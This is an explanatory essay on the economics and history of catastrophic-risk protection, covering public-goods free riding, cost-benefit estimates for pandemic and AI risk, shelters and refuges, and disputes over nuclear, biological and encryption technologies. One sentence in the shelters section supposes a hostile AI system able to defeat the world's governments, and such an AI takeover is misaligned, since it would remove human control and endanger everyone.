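But the country that pays will usually buy too little. The second stage of the programme, which also cost $10 billion, was worth $20 billion to the world. The large country's quarter of that is $5 billion, less than the stage would cost it, so it would stop after the first stage and the world would forgo a net gain of $10 billion. The large country would also pay the whole cost of the first stage for a quarter of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted both results for military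 alliances and other international organisations. They supported their prediction with data from NATO and the United Nations, where the larger members paid more than their proportional share.

A second large country can make it less likely that anyone builds the programme. Suppose that two countries each receive a quarter of the benefit, so that either would build if it knew the other wouldn't. Building brings a certain gain of $2.5 billion. Waiting brings $12.5 billion if the other country builds and nothing if it doesn't, so the two options are equally attractive when the other has a 20% chance of building. If both countries behave alike and choose at the same time without talking, each builds with a probability of 20%, and there is a 64% chance that neither does. Real governments can talk, but each still has a reason to wait for the other to build.

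### What protection is worth to people alive today

Olson's condition matters in practice only if some country has a large enough stake. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States does. They assess nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters with the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already use for transport and pollution.

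They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers into a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

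Their proposed package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, nuclear arms control, research on AI safety and a network that would search wastewater for new pathogens. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
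2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, its present value is $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those life-years are worth $517 billion. That exceeds the cost of the package, even without counting benefits to foreigners or people not yet born. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

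The weak point is the estimate that the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. No experiment could confirm that judgement. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. If the risk is 1.85%, the package would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it, which is easy to believe. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to believe that the package removes more than half of it.

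Their argument about ordinary pandemics relies less on guesswork. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic part of the package would cost less than that. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, an annual risk of 1%, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction.

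If the United States would gain from paying for the package by itself, free riding between countries can't explain why it hasn't done so. American spending on biosecurity was about $3 billion in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley report that it has not grown much since. They blame psychology and a collective action problem among citizens. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for it bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. There is more hope of overcoming free riding within a country than between countries, because a national government can tax everybody once enough voters care, which no institution can do worldwide.

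National self-interest justifies paying for risk reduction only up to a certain price. A measure that achieved the same 0.1-point cut for $1 trillion would cost more than the $646 billion it was worth to the United States. Shulman and Thornley note that a group of countries could still gain by splitting the bill. Those countries would then face the familiar problem of who pays.

### How much to spend on AI risk

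In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reached even larger numbers for AI alone. He began with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

His model treats society as a single decision-maker who divides income between consumption and safety. At the best division,

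$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

where $s$ is the share of GDP spent on safety, $\eta$ is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, $\delta$ is the risk itself, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones's rough lower figures are 0.01 for $\eta$, 1% for $\delta$ and 180 for $v$. Their product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

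For the full calculation, he assumed a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. He also assumed that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

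Jones was unsure of the inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values, still giving no weight to future generations. The average result was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was right in 65.1% of the simulations, but spending nothing was right in 33.1%. To see why the answer can drop to zero, let $\xi$ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ the number of years, and $W$ the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The first dollar is worth spending only if, approximately,

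$$\xi \times T \times W > 1$$

With Jones's central values, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending is only one-fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and society should not spend the money.

So the case for spending 8% of GDP depends heavily on $\xi$. In his simulations, Jones treated every value from 0 to 0.99 as equally likely, which largely reflects ignorance about AI safety research. A reader who thinks such research mostly fails can accept his value of life, his estimate of the risk and his reasoning, and still reject his conclusion.

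The model also assumes a single decision-maker, who has nobody to free ride on, so it can be used to estimate what safety is worth to a country but not whether anyone there will pay for it. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and reports that Jones sees the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would not change the outcome and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should keep racing. A large country may therefore have ample reason to pay for safety even when its companies don't.

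### Protection that mainly benefits future people

Self-interest won't fund every kind of protection. A disaster that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad for people alive today as one that kills everybody, but for anyone who cares about future generations, the last 1% may matter more than all the rest, because those survivors could rebuild. A government that serves only its present citizens will therefore spend too little on ensuring that some people survive.

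A policy concerned only with people now living would neglect what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later restart civilisation. Such a policy would also rank dangers differently from one concerned with humanity's long-term future. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save people now living but a less effective way to prevent extinction.

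Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on the value of future lives. One reason is that protective measures overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a wastewater-monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever came second would remove only 0.25. The most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so the extra measures justified only by the value of future lives would have less risk left to remove.

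This reply is more persuasive when the reduction in risk is stated in percentage points than in lives. On Bostrom's assumption of $10^{16}$ future lives, cutting the risk by 0.25 percentage points saves an expected 25 trillion lives, and anyone who accepts that figure won't be content with "almost as much".

Shulman and Thornley's second argument is political. A government that gave future lives such overwhelming weight would have to tax its citizens heavily for tiny reductions in risk, and they would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley would rather persuade people to pay voluntarily for their moral commitments and have the government spend what people are willing to give. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. They are encouraged by a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction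 to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, rising to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences. But people can agree with a survey question without being willing to pay, and $5 from every citizen would still be a tax.

### Shelters, bunkers and refuges

A bed in a shelter is a private good, but the shelter as a whole is closer to a club good. Until it fills up, members can share the air filters, the seed store and the guards without leaving less for one another, and non-members are kept out.

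How much a shelter protects depends on the threat. A well-stocked basement may be enough for nuclear fallout, which is most dangerous in the first days and weeks. Surviving a nuclear winter would require years of food, since some climate studies suggest that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests for that long. People sheltering from an engineered virus would have to get inside before any of them caught it and stay there until the danger had passed. A shelter would help least against a hostile AI system capable of defeating the world's governments, because such a system could presumably get into the shelter too.

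Self-interest is enough to explain private demand for shelters. If a person has a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe this decade and values their life at $7 million, a place in a shelter that always worked would be worth about $70,000 to them. People who are richer or more frightened would pay more.

The same building can also supply a public good. If its occupants are the only people to survive, every later generation owes its existence to them. But a private owner has no reason to pay for that benefit and will probably fill the building with family and friends. A refuge meant to restart civilisation needs farmers, doctors, mechanics and enough unrelated adults to sustain a population, so there could be many private bunkers and still too few refuges of this kind.

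The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff criticised private bunkers in his 2022 book *Survival of the Richest*. He described a meeting with five wealthy men who wanted advice on surviving the collapse of society. They worried about how to control their armed guards once money became worthless, and Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now. He objected to the outlook behind such plans, in which rich people use money and technology to escape damage they helped cause.

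Olson's arithmetic shows how private escape could weaken shared protection. The large country that gained $12.5 billion from the pandemic programme was willing to pay $10 billion for it. If it already had shelters that would prevent 30% of its losses, the programme would be worth only $8.75 billion to it. It wouldn't pay for the programme, and the other 99 countries would lose $37.5 billion of protection. Even shelters that prevented only slightly more than a fifth of the country's losses would have this effect.

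The same thing could happen with a wealthy donor, or with an executive whose company is adding to the danger, but it is much less certain that it does. Rushkoff's meeting with five men is an anecdote, and it can't show that bunker owners give less to pandemic prevention or lobby against it. In a disaster, a bunker owner would still lose most of what the money was for, including the companies, the hospitals and nearly everyone outside, so even a selfish billionaire has good reason to prevent one. Someone who builds a bunker may simply be taking the risk more seriously than other people do.

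Rushkoff's criticism has less force against refuges designed to preserve the species, since it doesn't matter whether any particular rich person survives in them. A government could staff them with rotating volunteers who have no control over public budgets or dangerous laboratories, so the refuges wouldn't make anyone with the power to prevent a catastrophe feel safer. The criticism is weaker still for an island country that can feed itself and close its borders in a pandemic, because it could shelter its whole population and its taxpayers have an ordinary interest in paying for the preparations.

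Refuges would still prevent extinction only in a narrow range of disasters. The catastrophe would have to kill everyone outside, including submarine crews and people on remote islands, while sparing the people inside and leaving a planet on which they could grow food. If some people outside would have survived anyway, the refuge may speed up the recovery, but it would not have prevented extinction. This is a reason to build a few refuges cheaply and spend most of the money on preventing the catastrophe, which would also save the billions of people who could not fit in a refuge.

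## From state monopoly to private hands: disputes over dual-use technology, 1945 to 2018

Preventing a catastrophe partly means deciding who may hold the power to cause one. Since 1945, governments, companies and scientists have argued over who should control a series of dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial and destructive uses. The first was nuclear energy, and the earliest American plan for it would have barred both companies and countries from owning the dangerous parts.

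### Who should own uranium

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that they began with the popular idea of a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, and decided that it couldn't work.

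Making fuel for power stations involves much the same steps as making explosive for bombs, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the product. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary jobs. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would then have a strong reason to cheat too.

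The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and building large power stations, provided the Authority had first treated the fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. If atomic power developed on a large scale, the consultants expected about half of it to be open to competition.

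Ownership would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a warning, whatever its owner says it is for.

The plan relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so nobody could make a bomb without it. The consultants remarked that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Most later disputes have been about technologies that do not depend on a single material in this way.

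*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that its plan had drawbacks. The line between safe and dangerous activities would move as science advanced. In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, the report also accepted that the plan would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly on the bomb, which was expected to end anyway.

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He made one major change by adding swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could veto. His speech, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gave lack of time as the reason, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of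 Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and talks about enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, though friendly to Washington, had also complained about American inflexibility.

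A United Nations commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its uranium deposits to an international agency while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A better order of steps might have brought the two sides closer, but it probably wouldn't have produced an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later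 Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

### Private reactors and public insurance

While Baruch was negotiating, Congress was deciding who could own atomic technology inside the United States. One bill, May-Johnson, provided for military oversight. Scientists feared for the future of their research and became political activists in the debate, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts.

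In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave control of atomic energy to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission appointed by the President. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could fuel a bomb. It also owned every plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time, though companies could run these plants under contract. Researchers could have fissionable material only in amounts too small for a weapon.

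This resembled the consultants' plan for the world, with one owner for the dangerous steps and licences for others, but the purpose was different. The Justice Department (1957) later explained that the American monopoly had been crucial in international relations and that the law was meant to protect and prolong it.

By 1954 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and, as *Atomic Energy Acts* notes, extreme secrecy no longer served much purpose. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own reactors, although the government still owned the fuel. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mostly to international prestige. Forecasters saw no immediate need for atomic electricity in the United States, but officials worried that countries short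 of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it developed the technology first. Eisenhower (1954), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, also said that private investment would eventually spare taxpayers an enormous cost.

Time's *The Congress* described the Senate filibuster over the bill as one of the bitterest ever. It was set off by a dispute over Eisenhower's plan for the Commission to buy electricity from private companies. Two years later Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government build six pilot reactors itself, because they thought industry was moving too slowly. Their bill narrowly failed. Both sides wanted more reactors quickly, and the Commission was responsible for both promoting the industry and protecting the public from it.

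The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex and less familiar type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the Commission decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The Commission then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. It refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisers' report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

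Companies also wanted protection against the cost of an accident. Private insurers offered about $60 million of cover for each reactor, four times the most they had offered any other industry, but a serious accident could cost far more. An executive at General Electric told Congress that his company would stop work on a power station already under construction unless the government helped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insuring Against Catastrophe* recounts how Willis Gale, the chairman of Commonwealth Edison, argued that everyone should share the risk through the federal government, since everyone would benefit from competitive atomic power.

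The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 largely gave the companies what they wanted. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million from private insurers and capped liability for a single accident at the total, $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, set a limit because he did not want to give the industry a blank cheque, but he chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. Congress could vote more money after an accident. In return for the insurance, the Commission had to accept public hearings on reactor applications and the publication of its safety advisers' reports.

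Some of the opponents favoured nuclear power. A panel set up by Congress had warned in 1956 that federal insurance would threaten private atomic enterprise. It thought there were still two or three years to gather experience before a lack of insurance held the industry back. Holifield objected that the law was an uneconomic subsidy, but changed his mind in the 1960s.

The size of the subsidy depended on how bad an accident could be. In 1957 a study for the Commission put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. In such an accident, private insurers would have covered less than 1% of the property damage and the government about 7%. Victims would have had to bear the rest of this externality or ask Congress for help. The Act did have one advantage for victims, since a company with no cap and too little insurance might have gone bankrupt and paid them less. The industry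 now carries more of the cost. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* describes a scheme in which the operators of certain large reactors must also carry shared industry insurance, paid for through deferred premiums.

In 1964 Congress let companies own nuclear fuel too. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that government ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry, but stressed that the government would keep the necessary control. Section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) preserved all the government's existing powers to regulate nuclear material. A utility could now own enriched uranium and profit from it but could not decide alone what to do with it, so the state kept control over its destructive use.

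### A secret state programme

State control did not guarantee safety, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile such weapons. At about the same time, it began setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on weapons under the cover of a civilian medical enterprise. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned little about the network until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, described the programme in his 1999 book *Biohazard*.

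The consultants of 1946 would have recognised the problem that a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much alike from outside. Biological weapons also don't depend on a rare ore that an international agency could buy up.

Secrecy also made it easier to hide accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a parallel army programme's laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

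The collapse of the Soviet Union created another danger, because a state can keep its monopoly on dangerous knowledge only as long as it can pay the people who have it. Many weapons scientists went unpaid, and Western governments funded civilian research for them, partly to discourage them from selling their skills abroad.

### Scientists govern themselves

Biologists in the United States had tried to regulate their own research before politicians did. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should wait. The National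 Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

Researchers respected the pause, and the worst fears about the technique have not come true. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, but conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on government grants, which gave the guidelines force. Companies without such grants followed them voluntarily. The participants also concentrated on accidents and set aside deliberate misuse.

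Some critics asked why scientists should decide which risks their neighbours would run. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT. After a panel of residents had studied the question, the council allowed the work to go ahead under local rules.

Deliberate misuse became harder to ignore in 2001, when someone sent letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. If so, a private individual carried out the attack using training and materials from the state.

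A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The Fink report identified seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing through their universities' existing safety committees, and journals to decide for themselves what to print. It also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board could give advice but could not forbid an experiment or a publication.

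The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced its first hard case in 2005. Government scientists had sequenced the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and used it to rebuild the virus. *Nature* and *Science* were about to publish the work. The board supported publication, judging that the benefit to vaccines and disease surveillance outweighed the risk. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had opposed it, unless the government had classified it. In the *New York Times*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publication extremely foolish and likened the genome to a weapon design.

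Publication moved the knowledge out of government hands, but only some of the ability to use it. Anyone could now read the sequence, but rebuilding the virus still took skill, equipment and made-to-order DNA. Defenders of publication could point to these obstacles. Joy and Kurzweil worried that the obstacles would shrink over the years, while nobody could ever withdraw the sequence.

The next dispute, over H5N1 bird flu, was longer and more bitter. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, although doctors may have missed milder cases. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out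 the details that would let others repeat the work.

The researchers replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics answered that few countries could use the information that way, and that an accident in one laboratory could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to selected people. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers, approving Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

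The Fink committee had wanted someone to review dangerous experiments before they began. But by the time the board saw these papers, it had little choice, because the viruses existed and many people knew the main results. The Dutch government exercised stronger control by requiring Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. The American government used an older form of control in 2014, when it paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such experiments before funding them. The review did not cover research paid for entirely with private money.

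### When the state gave up on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and dissidents, but also criminals and spies. In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case.

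In 1993 the US government offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a spare key to each device. Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance, companies said foreign customers would refuse to buy such products, and a researcher found a way to block the government's access. The plan failed, and in 2000 the government greatly relaxed its rules on exporting encryption.

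Control of encryption failed because it was software that anyone could copy and powerful industries wanted it to spread. The failure may have been for the best, since online commerce came to depend on strong encryption and its misuse has not caused anything close to a global catastrophe. The dispute is therefore good evidence that software is hard to contain, but weak evidence that spreading a more destructive technology would turn out as well.

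### The fear of small groups

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, turned these worries into a general argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large, secret programmes, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge, so individuals and small groups could misuse them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Rob Reid describes much the same change as privatising the apocalypse.

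Joy proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies altogether. He admired the Acheson-Lilienthal report and hoped that scientists would again support international control. But by his own account, the new technologies lacked the bottleneck that had made the 1946 plan conceivable. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected that he had projected technical trends into the future without accounting for the laws, institutions and habits that would shape them. Giving up whole fields would also mean losing the medicines they could produce, and any country that refused to join might end up with the only experts.

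In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a serious setback. This was his personal judgement, and no data could confirm it. He worried as much about accidents as about terrorism, since a well-meaning scientist could release a pathogen by mistake. He offered a bet that by 2020 an accident or a terrorist attack would cause a million casualties in a single event. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but nobody has established whether it began with a laboratory accident.

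Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, joked about the trend with what he called Moore's law of mad science, after the rule of thumb about steadily improving computer chips. Under this law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, or 20 points in 30 years. If the threshold fell from 160 to 140 on a standard IQ scale, the share of people above it would grow about 120-fold, from roughly one in 30,000 to one in 260. The calculation shows how a steady fall in difficulty can produce a sudden rise in the number of capable people. It is worthless as a measurement, because nobody knows the threshold, and money, equipment, patience and practical skill may matter more than IQ.

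In *The Future of Violence* (2015), the legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum asked how the spread of dual-use technology into private hands would affect government. Citizens give the state power over them partly because it protects them from violence. Wittes and Blum described a world of "many-to-many" threats, in which many people can attack many others from far away, often anonymously. A state can't protect its citizens from such attacks just by policing its own territory. They thought governments would need more help from one another and from the private companies that run networks and sell sensitive equipment. They also argued that surveillance can sometimes protect liberty, because people who live in fear of attack aren't free.

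The state may abuse the powers this remedy gives it, and Biopreparat shows how much a government can hide. The argument is also stronger for some examples than for others. A hacker can already harm people on another continent, but a drone attack by one person would usually be a local tragedy, and neither example shows that one person could kill millions.

In work published from 2016 to 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres asked who would destroy the world if they could do it by pushing a button. Most terrorists have political aims that require some people, usually their own supporters, to survive, but Torres described several groups that might push it. Some religious believers think that they must bring about the end of the world. Some radical environmentalists think that the Earth would be better off without people. A strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might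 conclude that ending all life would end all suffering. And some people, like certain school shooters, simply want to kill as many others as they can.

This weakens the comforting argument that nobody rational would use a weapon that kills everyone, because some of these people could reason consistently from their own beliefs. It is weaker evidence of how many would act. Holding a belief in private, or writing about it in a diary, is very different from spending years on a difficult technical project, and people who want to die in a massacre may have little patience for laboratory work. In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, Torres also considered the possibility that writing about such people could give them ideas.

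## Where the phrase "privatising the apocalypse" comes from and what it argues

Rob Reid became interested in existential risk through writing fiction. He founded the company behind Rhapsody, an early music-streaming service, before becoming a novelist. His novel *After On* (2017) has a subplot about a cult that hopes to please God by killing everyone on Earth with an engineered pathogen. Reid interviewed scientists to get the biology right, and the subject has worried him ever since.

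In autumn 2018 Reid wrote four essays on existential risk for the website Medium. In March 2019 he and the investor Naval Ravikant discussed the essays' ideas on Reid's podcast, After On, in *End Games (part one)* and a sequel. The TED conference then invited Reid to speak at about ten days' notice, and in April he gave the talk *How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity* (2019).

The phrase "privatising the apocalypse" does not appear in that talk. In the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Reid uses the word "privatize" only about money. He said bankers took huge risks, kept the gains and left everyone else with a $22 trillion bill.

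Reid was using the phrase by 24 April 2021, when the neuroscientist Sam Harris released "Engineering the Apocalypse", a special episode of his podcast, Making Sense (2021). In it, Reid said, "I call this sort of thing privatizing the apocalypse." This doesn't prove he coined the phrase, and he may have used it earlier, perhaps in the Medium essays. On 11 March 2026 it became the title of another episode with Harris, Making Sense's *Privatizing the Apocalypse* (2026).

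Reid used "this sort of thing" to mean the experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He said the virologists may have consulted an internal review board, but nobody outside could forbid the gamble, and they needed outside permission only to publish. He contrasted them with the American and Soviet leaders of the Cold War, who represented hundreds of millions of citizens and worked under some checks and balances. Reid called the leaders' brinkmanship "a perverse form of public good", meaning that people acting for a public had decided to risk annihilation, whereas the virologists had made that decision on their own behalf. This differs from the economists' definition of a public good.

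Other writers had already used similar language about people buying private protection from disasters. In an essay carried by Common Dreams (2007) and NOW Toronto, Naomi Klein wrote about wildfires in southern California, where some houses survived because a private service had protected them. She compared these "privatized disaster services" to the Rapture, in which God saves the chosen and leaves the rest to burn. Longreads (2020) published a writer's account of Vivos, a company selling places in bunkers in South Dakota, which he thought was also selling "a vision of a post-state future". Kirsch (2023), in *Doomsday Prepping as Prophecy, Predestination, and Media Spectacle*, likewise treats buying bunkers and stockpiling food as consumer behaviour. Reid's phrase is instead about private individuals gaining the power to cause a disaster.

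### The argument, step by step

Reid's TED talk contains most of the argument, and he filled in the rest in later interviews:

1. Before the Cold War, nobody could destroy civilisation. Since then, a few heads of state have been able to.
2. Every year, some people kill as many strangers as they can.
3. The technology they can get limits how many they kill.
4. Biological tools are quickly becoming cheaper and easier to use.
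5. The number of people who could cause a catastrophe will therefore grow until it includes some who want to.

The first step matters because restraining even a few people has been so expensive. Nuclear weapons generally take a state's resources and years of visible work, so rivals have warning. Even so, Reid told The Jordan Harbinger Show in 2019, humanity has spent trillions of dollars keeping "two-ish people" from blowing up the world. Spies, summits and the threat of retaliation would be useless against thousands of people whom nobody can identify. His count of two simplifies a little, since the secret Soviet programme Biopreparat shows that governments can pursue mass killing by other means, but the number of governments is still small.

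For the second step, Reid estimated on the page for After On's *End Games (part two)* that at least 1,000 suicidal mass murderers strike each year, though he told Harbinger that a stricter count might give 500. His main example was the gunman who killed 58 people in Las Vegas and shot and injured another 422. Reid reasoned that this man would have kept killing if he could. That seems right, but wanting to kill hundreds of strangers is very different from wanting to kill everyone. Reid acknowledged that nobody knows whether the gunman would have gone that far.

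The evidence for the third step is good but limited. Ten attackers in Chinese schools, armed with knives, hammers and cleavers, together killed roughly as many people as one gunman did at Newtown, Connecticut. The pilot Andreas Lubitz killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain. But knives, guns and airliners come ready-made, and Lubitz already knew how to fly, whereas a pathogen has to be made, which may take months of careful work and can fail without the maker knowing why. The comparison therefore applies to biology only if the fourth step holds to a very large degree.

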